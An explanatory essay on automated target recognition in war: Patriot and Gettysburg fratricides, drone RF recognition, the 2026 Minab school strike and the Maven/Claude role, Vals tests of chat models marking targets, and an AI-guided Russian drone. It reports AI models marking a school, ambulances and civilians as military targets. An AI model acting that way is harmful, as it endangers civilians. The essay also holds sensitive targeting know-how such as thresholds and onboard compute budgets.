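Suppose a missile would kill six people and an aircraft carries two. The battery should fire if the track is more than 25% likely to be a missile. Now suppose that 20 silent friendly aircraft will fit the missile profile over a whole campaign. If the enemy fires 100 such missiles, 83% of the matching tracks are missiles and the crew should shoot. If the enemy fires two, the crew sees the same symbol on the screen but should wait, because only 9% of the matching tracks are missiles.

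The Defense Science Board made a similar criticism. It argued that Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but that in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy ballistic missile. It recommended giving operators more control.

A crew may also be able to wait and look again. The RAF's board of inquiry estimated that the Patriot operators had about one minute, and thought that if they had delayed firing, the Tornado would probably have been reclassified as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and engage early.

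How long the crew can wait before firing depends on the object's speed. Suppose the object is 30 kilometres away, the battery has to hit it at least 5 kilometres out, and an interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach that distance. At 300 metres per second the object takes 83 seconds to get there, so the crew can watch it for 73 seconds before firing. At 900 metres per second they have only 18 seconds. Waiting until the last moment also gives up the chance of a second shot.

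After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force reversed the default and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask for permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the new rule was never tested. International law also has a presumption for cases of doubt, but someone still has to turn it into a procedure that takes no more than a minute.

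### What Hawley found in the crews

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. The system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator intervenes. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less to confuse with a target. Early studies found the automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and the Army initially advised against using it.

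The Army changed its mind during the 1991 Gulf War, when ballistic missiles left too little time for manual control and crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army left the war confident in the system. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 working paper, but the warning had little effect.

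After the 2003 shootdowns, a general asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that this is largely impossible. People are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and when it goes wrong they need time to work out what is happening. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

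Training had also consisted largely of drills with set procedures. The Tornado inquiry found that the crew had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the particular threats from Iraq. Like the software, operators trained this way learn a closed set of situations, and Hawley thinks the drills make them brittle in the same way.

The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to decisions to fire, and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Trainees now learn how to question a classification. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not substantially longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 kept occurring in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

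He gives no error rates from before and after the changes, so we cannot tell from his account how much they helped. It is one insider's view, though the 1992 paper means it is not just hindsight. He also does not want crews to distrust the machine on principle. Operators who insisted on checking every track could be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once.

### The Gettysburg shootdown

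A similar error occurred on 22 December 2024, and the US Navy published its investigation a year later. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi movement. It shot down an F/A-18 returning to the carrier, and the crew ejected and survived. It then fired at a second F/A-18, but the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the aircraft, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

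IFF was again part of the problem. Gettysburg's equipment had failed intermittently, and the sailors on duty did not know it wasn't working. The data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions was also unreliable, and the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises human causes, citing too little joint training, poor cohesion, and a failure on the cruiser to challenge mistakes forcefully. Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

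The two jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", whereas the Tornado had appeared as a missile. The crew still believed the jets to be anti-ship cruise missiles (The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025)). "Unknown" in effect meant "none of the known classes", and the crew, who were under attack, replaced it with the class they were expecting. A system that rejects unfamiliar objects therefore prevents errors only if its users can accept "unknown" as an answer.

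Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the carrier group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what had been identified as a missile, and that a voice then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

Task & Purpose reports that investigators held the captain responsible and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy also discovered that Gettysburg was not the only ship with the fault in how IFF worked with other systems. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the ships' combat system and begun 15 training initiatives.

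### Drones missing from the library

Small drones give air defences a problem that Patriot's designers did not have, because new models appear constantly and people can build their own from parts. One way to recognise a drone is by the radio signals it exchanges with its operator for control and video, because their pattern differs between types. Many recognition methods assume that every drone belongs to a type in their library.

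Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, tested a method that can also label a signal "unknown". They used recordings of 24 types of drone and flight controller, plus background signals. They trained the method on the background and 19 of the types, leaving out the other five. The software turns three milliseconds of signal into a picture of frequency against time, which a neural network then classifies.

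To reject signals from unknown drones, Gao and colleagues extended OpenMax, which moves part of a class's score to "unknown" when an input lies far from that class's typical example. They used a second network to generate imitation signals of the known types, kept the imitations that the classifier got wrong, labelled them "unknown", and retrained only the classifier's last stage on them. The idea is that these misclassified imitations lie near the boundaries between known types, where signals from unknown drones are also likely to fall.

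The finished system correctly identified 95.1% of samples from known classes and rejected 96.1% of samples from unknown types. Plain OpenMax on the same network rejected about two percentage points fewer of the unknown samples. The whole process takes around 80 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a live system.

These results are much better than those for look-alike photographs or military vehicles, but the test conditions were favourable. Fifteen of the drone types were recorded indoors, hovering five metres from the receiver. The other nine were recorded outdoors at several distances, but Gao and colleagues used only the nearest recordings because some of the more distant signals were too weak or missing. An air-defence unit would want to recognise a drone long before it was that close.

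Noise still made a large difference. Drones transmit in bursts, so some samples would have contained only background, and the researchers filtered out the quiet parts. Without this step, the system rejected only 65% of samples from unknown types. One reason may be that "background" was a known class, so the system would have recognised a quiet moment from an unfamiliar drone as background.

False alarms would also be a problem. The system gave about 10% of background samples some other label, which in use would mean reporting a drone that wasn't there. Of all the samples it called unknown, 84% were unknown. It wrongly rejected about 4.8% of known samples, a rate calculated from the published figures. If only 100 of 10,000 samples came from unknown types, it would catch 96 of them but also flag about 475 known ones, so only 17% of the samples it called unknown would be unknown. Combining many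 samples from the same drone should help, as long as the errors do not all have the same cause.

This method has no signal to recognise when a drone follows a stored route without transmitting, or when its operator steers it through a fibre-optic cable. Radar can still track the drone, but Gao and colleagues note that radar is poor at distinguishing types and has trouble with small, slow objects near the ground.

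The method is presented as a way to detect illegal drones, but a drone of an unknown type is not necessarily illegal. One of the five types left out was the DJI Phantom 3, an ordinary consumer drone. Whether a Phantom is an intruder depends on who is flying it, where and why, and an attacker could just as well use a type that is in the library.

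## The school at Minab

Whether a building is a military target also depends on who uses it and for what. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in conflicts, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. In March, an Iranian-American journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* objected that nobody outside the regime had confirmed its figures.

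The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) reports that a preliminary military investigation found US forces had hit the school by accident while attacking a neighbouring naval base. The base belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and according to Military Times was less than 100 yards from the school.

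The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile launched from ships, according to Just Security. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had prepared the coordinates in advance. The school could therefore only have been recognised before the launch.

### What the satellite pictures showed

The school building had once been part of the base. Cohen and colleagues and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which carried an analysis by the Washington Post, describe how the site changed:

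| Date | What satellite pictures show |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The later school building and the base in one compound |
| 2015 to 2016 | A wall or fence between the two, and separate entrances to the school |
| December 2025 | Dozens of people in the school's courtyard, apparently playing |

Most of these clues are in the area around the building. A detector that labelled it "building" would have been right in every picture but missed the change.

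There were also clues outside the satellite imagery. The school had a website, and online maps labelled it as a school, the Associated Press noted in a report quoted in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* describes the site as unmistakably a school by then, with painted walls, play areas and sports fields.

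The Philadelphia Inquirer adds that the school may still have had links with the Guard's navy, and the journalist quoted by Fox News said it taught the children of navy families, but neither link would make the school a military building.

### When a picture cannot settle the question

A picture can help to decide between two uses of a building only if it is more likely under one use than under the other. In terms of odds, with $M$ for military use, $S$ for use as a school and $x$ for the picture:

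$$\frac{P(M \mid x)}{P(S \mid x)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(x \mid M)}{P(x \mid S)}$$

Suppose military records are right about 95% of buildings like this one and the rest are schools. Before anyone looks at a new picture, the odds are 19 to 1 that the building is military. The picture then shows playground markings, which are 50 times as common at schools as at military buildings. The odds become 19 to 50, and the probability of military use drops from 95% to about 28%.

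Now suppose soldiers have moved out of a barracks and a school has moved in, but nobody has yet painted a playground or built a gate. The picture is equally likely under both uses, so the last fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 95%. A sharper camera or a more accurate network would not change that probability. Telling the two uses apart would require other information, such as a list of local schools or a record of who arrives at the building each morning. The opposite error is also possible, because soldiers who take over a school may leave its playground unchanged.

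Minab seems to have been an easier case than this, because the pictures contained evidence of the new use. To benefit from it, the military had to check the pictures for a change of use and then correct its records.

### What Maven does

The US military planned many of its strikes in Iran with the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. The system combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one program. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can also suggest targets and help users rank them and choose weapons, which reduces planning from hours or days to minutes.

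Maven includes object recognition of the kind described in earlier sections. *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, a newsletter article by benvanroo, reports that Maven's vision models were trained on at least four million labelled military objects. The article divides an attack into six steps: identifying objects of interest, locating them, filtering them down to lawful targets, ranking them, assigning them to units and firing. By 2024 Maven could perform four of them.

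Maven also included Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic. Accounts of Claude's role differ. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents, and The New York Times (2026) reported that it did not directly create targets but helped to identify points of interest. Military Times says it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

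US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Each target may have received more attention than that, because many people work in parallel and staff would have prepared fixed sites such as the Minab base long beforehand. But the military still had to do a lot of checking, either before the war or very quickly once it began.

### The accuracy figures quoted for Maven

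After the strike, Military Times reported that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. It attributed these figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Because the data are from 2024 or earlier, Maven may have been more or less accurate in Iran in 2026. The article also cites an accuracy of 25%, but that figure comes from the Air Force test described earlier, not from Maven.

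It is also unclear whether Maven missed the other 40% of objects or misidentified them. Only misidentification would put harmless vehicles on a target list. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluators should examine whether such systems suit the conditions in which people use them, and those conditions include the speed of the work.

Even a current figure would measure the wrong ability for the Minab case. Albergotti's sources say that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while the base was a fixed site that planners would have selected in advance. If so, nobody needed software to find the building or recognise it as a building. Its location was already known, and the error was in the record of its purpose.

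Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, had no inside knowledge of the strike but came to a similar view. He told Military Times that it was almost certainly aimed at given coordinates, and that the main problem was how close the base was to the school.

### Why the school was still a target

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gather intelligence and build target lists before a war. Officials had told The New York Times a week earlier that new technology was an unlikely cause. Cohen and colleagues reported more specifically that Centcom had drawn up the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

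In June, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and entered a remark in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets, so the remark never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

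That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, said in 2020 that the database could not meet current needs. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

The Los Angeles Times also mentions a New York Times report that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. Pictures from about 2019 would have shown the wall and the separate entrances, which were in place by 2016, so old pictures alone cannot explain the error. The label in the database must have been older than the pictures, or nobody had compared the two properly.

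Old records are a predictable source of such errors. If a share $c$ of sites changes use each year, the share of records that are wrong after $t$ years without a check is

$$1-(1-c)^t$$

If 1% of sites change use each year, about 3% of records are wrong after three years, 7% after seven and 18% after twenty. A list of 1,000 targets left unchecked for seven years would include about 70 sites with a new use, though most of them might be empty or still military. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former DIA analyst who said that internal rules required a fresh check every three to five years, and that the agency routinely failed to do this.

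Commanders may also have known that the records were old. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons' Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn* repeats a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about out-of-date intelligence on Iranian targets because they wanted targets quickly. Military doctrine also includes an optional check called target vetting, in which officials review new pictures and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". According to The Decoder, Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

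Bloomberg gave AI a larger share of the blame in September 2026. According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, Bloomberg's report blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI, and said some Centcom staff had depended too heavily on Maven to select targets. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no published evidence establishes that an AI system chose the school by itself. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that people made the final decisions about what to attack.

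The three explanations are compatible. Maven could have worked as Palantir intended, displayed a wrong record and still contributed to the deaths if its users trusted it more than they would have trusted a paper file, much as Patriot crews trusted their screens. Woodcock and Dorsey make this argument. They think AI turned the bad intelligence into strikes faster and left less time to check it, though AI probably did not create that intelligence.

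Whether staff would have found the mistake without Maven is still disputed. They might not have, since people reviewed the building several times before the war and never corrected the record. But a slower campaign would have given them another chance. Settling the question would require Maven's logs, which should show whether it suggested the school or only displayed an existing target, what warnings it displayed, and how long anyone spent on the entry.

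The evidence for all three explanations comes largely from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect their own organisation. Bloomberg produced both the June report in the Los Angeles Times and the September report, so the two are not independent. As late as 26 November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that former officials thought the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

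Centcom also had few people to protect civilians from such mistakes. Military Times reports that the Pentagon had cut the command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

### Comparing pictures by machine

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Software can align an old picture of a site with a new one, compare them pixel by pixel and mark the differences. It needs no list of classes to do this, so it could detect a new wall without being able to recognise a school. According to his sources, human reviewers who noticed an anomaly in the last day or two before the strike would normally have requested such a comparison, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

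Comparing pictures from 2013 and 2016 would very probably have shown the wall and the new entrance. But to be useful, the comparison would have to run automatically on every site. If reviewers must first notice something odd, the software only checks sites that already look suspicious.

Running it everywhere would produce many alarms, because shadows, seasons, parked vehicles and new sheds also change a picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list has 10,000 sites and 300 of them have changed use. The software flags 90% of those 300, but also 20% of the other 9,700:

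| | Sites | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Changed use | 300 | 270 |
| Same use | 9,700 | 1,940 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,210 |

Only about 12% of the flagged sites have a new use. Checking all the flagged sites, at half an hour each, would take about 1,100 hours, or one week's work for 28 analysts. A military preparing for war could spare that many analysts for a week, but a small staff could not do the work overnight. The software would also miss 30 sites whose use had changed, including any where the change left no visible trace.

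Public information could help with some of those. The Los Angeles Times reports that some targeting experts want an automatic check against sources such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. It also reports that the Pentagon introduced a similar AI project in June. Such a check would probably have flagged the Minab school. It would be less useful for a school that is missing from the map, and an enemy could abuse it by labelling a barracks as a school. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to investigate a site, but it does not prove what the site is used for.

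The analyst's 2019 remark is the main problem for Albergotti's argument. Someone had already noticed the change, but the information went no further. An alarm from better software would have been just as useless if it had gone into the same unconnected tool.

### The unpublished inquiry

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation on 13 March, led by a general from outside Centcom. The investigator submitted a report in April, according to the Los Angeles Times, but Centcom was still reviewing it in late June. President Trump said that month that it might never be possible to determine who was at fault, and that he did not think the United States was to blame.

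The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. On 13 July, members of Congress called on the Pentagon to release the findings of the investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

A separate review by DIA analysts had not begun by then. After a serious strike, they normally combine satellite pictures with other intelligence to assess its effects. CNN's sources, quoted in The Daily Beast, said Centcom never ordered this review and had restricted access to the investigation's material. One of them thought both inquiries could have run at once. A US official said in response that the independent investigation was meant to replace the review. In November the Pentagon was still declining to comment on the strike because of the investigation.

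### Commercial models and the same school

In November 2026 Vals, a company in San Francisco that evaluates AI models, published a test of whether widely available conversational models would mark military targets in pictures. One part used real satellite photographs of Minab from 2024 and 2025. The photographs show a wall between the school and the base.

Vals asked each model to identify military targets by giving coordinates or drawing boxes, and sometimes limited the answer to three targets. It counted the school as marked if a point fell within the building's outline or a box covered it. Each model had 32 trials under each condition. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 trials (69%) under the standard request, double the rate of any other company's model. OpenAI's three models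 never marked it.

With 22 marks in 32 independent trials, the underlying rate could plausibly lie between about 51% and 82%, and with no marks in 32, it could be as high as 9%. The gap between the two companies is too large to be due to chance, but all the trials concern one school, so they do not show how often either company's models would mark other schools.

A rate of zero is also ambiguous, because a model may have recognised the school or may have declined to mark anything. When Vals worded the request differently, the three OpenAI models marked the school in 9, 11 and 13 of 32 trials, while Opus 5.5 hardly changed, at 23. The OpenAI models evidently could not be relied on to exclude the school, so their zero was at least partly due to unwillingness to mark anything.

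Willingness can also change greatly between versions. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to satellite pictures, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. Because the older model rarely marked anything, it was unlikely to mark the school often. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and Vals links the change to it. The timing fits, but Anthropic may have changed other things between the two models, and its spokesperson did not directly address the question.

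The way Vals counted marks adds some uncertainty about whether Opus 5.5 mistook the school for a military building, because a box drawn too large around the base could also cover the school. The request also told the models to look for military targets, not to identify each building. Opus 5.5 might have named the school correctly if asked, in which case the fault would lie in its judgement rather than its recognition. A comparison with the real error would also require knowing how human analysts do with the same pictures and the same request.

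In another part of the test, the models examined computer-generated drone pictures of a battlefield. Some models marked ambulances, medical staff and surrendering soldiers, and Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians in one scene. The signs of protected status were visible in these pictures, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

None of this shows that Claude caused the strike in February. Vals called its work a simplified experiment and left out military doctrine, legal checks and human oversight. It used commercial models, whereas the Pentagon has access to some versions made for government. UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets* adds that the researchers did not ask the models to decide on strikes, because the models usually refused such requests. The researchers thought general-purpose models were still too slow for real-time targeting from a drone.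 They saw a more immediate risk that people would use these models to label large amounts of combat video, which engineers could use to train smaller targeting systems.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it prohibits the uses Vals simulated and is developing further safeguards against misuse involving drones. Google said its models are not designed for such purposes and that it forbids using them in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. xAI and DeepSeek, whose models also sometimes marked civilian objects, did not reply.

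Anthropic said the examples were "very clearly" against its rules and called the results unacceptable. It pointed out that Vals had tested Claude's image recognition, not its performance in any real military operation. It also said that, even in authorised settings, today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

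Anthropic had taken the same position before the war. Capital's *Modelele AI dezvoltate de OpenAI sau Anthropic pot fi păcălite* reports that the company told the Pentagon not to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current systems are too unreliable to make life-and-death decisions without human supervision. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the technology for any lawful military purpose.

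The Vals results support Anthropic's claim about reliability, at least for its own commercial model. However, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered the Minab strike if Admiral Cooper is right that people made the final decisions. The Pentagon's condition that a use be lawful doesn't rule out such a strike either, because planners who mistake a school for a naval building will also believe they are attacking a lawful target.

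According to the newsletter writer msukhareva, the US government banned Anthropic from its projects hours before the strikes on Iran began, but the military reportedly still used Claude in the strikes. NDTV cites a BBC report that the Pentagon has since removed Anthropic's models from its platforms, apart from some intelligence uses. OpenAI, Google and xAI have agreed this year to supply models for classified work.

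## The drone that chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia

At Minab, planners gave the missile its coordinates before launch. On 6 July 2026, Russian operators apparently sent a drone to a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and let its software pick the exact object to hit. The drone struck a building on the way and killed three people.

Most of the evidence comes from Kramer's New York Times investigation of 24 August, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, and from other outlets' reports on that investigation.

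### The crash

The drone was a Molniya, a small fixed-wing aircraft that Russia mass-produces. It flew in a group of about six, and Zaporizhzhia is 14 kilometres from the front line, according to Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, which carries more of the New York Times text in Romanian. According to Kramer, operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where the software would choose a target, most likely the propane tanks.

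The drone did not reach its target. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

The deaths therefore came from failed navigation. Nobody has reported that the software mistook the building or the people for a propane tank, and a drone with a perfect object detector would have hit the same wall on the same flight path. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, wrongly says that the drone struck the petrol station.

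Better navigation might have made the attack deadlier. If the drone had cleared the building and worked as the investigators think, it would have correctly recognised a propane tank in a city and blown it up.

It is unclear why the drone flew into the wall. Investigators say it carried pictures of the terrain, which it could compare with its camera's view to work out where it was. Pictures taken from above show where a building stands but don't directly show its height. Descriptions of the wreckage mention cameras but no lidar or radar, so the drone may not have been able to measure its distance from the wall directly.

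### What the wreckage shows

The case for self-targeting rests on four findings:

| Finding | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from the group | A fixed route, or control through a fibre-optic cable |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run neural networks | Navigation by camera |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | Navigation by camera |
| Code listing the kinds of object to attack | None that is obvious |

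The New York Times acknowledged that a missing antenna proves little by itself, since the drone could have been following a set route on autopilot, but added that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. However, a drone flying to a fixed point could need the chip just to navigate. The V2U, an earlier Russian drone with the same type of computer, navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

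The list of objects is much better evidence. Ukrainian officials say the computer was not encrypted, so they could read the code and see that propane tanks were on the list. But the list shows only what the software could look for, not that it had picked out a tank when the drone hit the wall.

Outside confirmation is limited. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in two drones were Jetson Orins, but those drones had failed to explode in earlier attacks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) notes that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Readers have only the word of Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia, for what that drone's computer contained.

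Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US research institute, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, though she has been sceptical of Ukrainian companies' claims about AI. Her conclusion holds only if the findings are right, a condition that headlines such as Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) leave out.

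The account is still plausible. Ukrainian experts say Russia had been testing AI-guided Molniyas since May, and Meduza reports that Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the July attack. Russia probably built this drone to select its final target, but it is less certain that the drone did so on 6 July.

### A short list of objects

Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If he is right, engineers trained it at least partly on simulated pictures, which can differ from real ones enough to cause errors.

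A detector that recognises only a few kinds of object treats everything else as background. If it recognises propane tanks and fuel pumps but not people, its output won't include a family visible beside a tank, and software that acts only on that output cannot take the family into account.

Adding "person" to the list would not protect people unless engineers also wrote a rule that calls off the attack when someone is near the target. A weapon meant to attack soldiers would also need to tell them from civilians. Bondar said in The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* (October 2025) that Ukrainian systems could tell a tank from a human, but that nobody had solved the problem of telling a soldier from a civilian.

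Ukrainian developers also use short lists of object types. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system* (2024) describes a system that recognises infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, air-defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. Civilians also drive cars and minivans, so a correct label does not always show that a vehicle is a military target. The software marks the objects it finds, and an operator decides which to attack.

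Military analyst Oleksii Hetman likewise explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that such software compares the camera's picture with stored examples and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. According to UNN, the drone heads for whatever most closely matches the stored image. Without a minimum threshold for similarity, such software would find a match even in an empty field. Gaps in the stored examples can cause further errors, as they do with radar images.

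Someone also has to decide what goes on the list. Local air-defence officials say that Russia's test drones in Zaporizhzhia have aimed at fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. They don't know why Russia chose these targets, but people Kramer describes only as the drone's operators chose civilian petrol stations long before any software searched for a propane tank.

### What a drone's computer can run

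A drone most needs its own software when it has lost its radio link and cannot send pictures to a data centre for analysis. It then has to rely on an onboard computer that is small, light and cheap enough to destroy with each attack. In 2025 The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, was selling vision modules for about $70, whereas a Jetson Orin costs from $249.

The computer must also give answers quickly enough to steer by. If a model needs $C$ operations to analyse one picture, the computer can perform $R$ operations per second, and the drone flies at speed $v$, the distance it covers between answers is

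$$d = \frac{vC}{R}$$

Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres per second. A small detector needs 10 billion operations per picture, and a large model that can describe a whole scene needs 10 trillion. The Jetson Orin in another Russian drone can do 67 trillion operations per second, International Business Times reports, but programs rarely use a chip fully, so suppose 20 trillion are available. The computer could run the large model twice a second, and the drone would travel 15 metres between answers. With a cheaper computer that has a hundredth of the power, the drone would travel 1.5 kilometres between answers, so it could reach its target before the first one. The small detector on that same computer would still give an answer every 1.5 metres.

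This is one reason developers choose small detectors with few classes over the large vision-language models that can search for almost any phrase. Bondar found that Ukrainian developers had given up on one huge platform for everything and were training small models, each suited to a type of drone or a part of the front, on small sets of pictures. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* (2025) quotes her as saying that these models are cheaper and easier to update. But a model made for one sector may encounter unfamiliar conditions in the next.

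More computing power would not fix everything, because much of Ukraine's combat footage comes from cheap analogue cameras, and no model can recover details the camera never recorded.

### Hiding objects from the software

Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia's defences include about 240 miles of anti-drone netting. People there have also propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. A tank still belongs to a known class of object, but the sheeting presents it in a new condition, which people hope will bring the software's score below its threshold.

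There are no published figures on whether this works. Even if it does, the result may not be safe, because a drone that finds no tank is still in the air with its explosives. It might pick another object, fly on or crash, and it is unclear which the Molniya's software would do.

The evidence on military camouflage is better but mostly anecdotal. The commander of a Ukrainian drone unit said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* that his unit had tried an AI guidance system a couple of times with inconclusive results, and that it could lock on only to targets that stood out clearly from their background. *Why Ukraine's AI Drones Aren't a Breakthrough Yet* (Homeland Security Newswire, June 2025) cites soldiers who said AI targeting worked best on flat, open ground and struggled in hills and forests.

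Developers have responded by changing what the software follows. Simple systems lock on to a patch of pixels, which can change completely when a vehicle drives into shadow. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told The Kyiv Independent that his software recognises the object itself and can keep following it through shadows and tree cover. This helps when the pilot has already seen the target in the open, but finding a hidden target is harder. According to Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци*, by May 2026 The New York Times was describing finding hidden targets, such as a camouflaged tank in a forest, as one of the most useful things AI did for Ukrainian pilots.

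Finding more hidden tanks usually means more false alarms. Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 3 for tanks in the open, 1.5 for camouflaged tanks and 0 for other large objects, such as tractors. The software marks anything that scores above its threshold:

| | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks in the open | 84% | 98% |
| Camouflaged tanks | 31% | 69% |
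| Other objects | 2% | 16% |

In an area with 10 camouflaged tanks and 100 other objects, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 raises the number of tanks the software marks from about 3 to 7. It also raises the number of other objects marked from about 2 to 16, so about 70% of the marks are wrong. The software can still help a pilot, who can look at all 23 marks and ignore the tractors, but it may be unfit to choose targets alone, because a drone that attacked every mark would mostly hit objects that aren't tanks.

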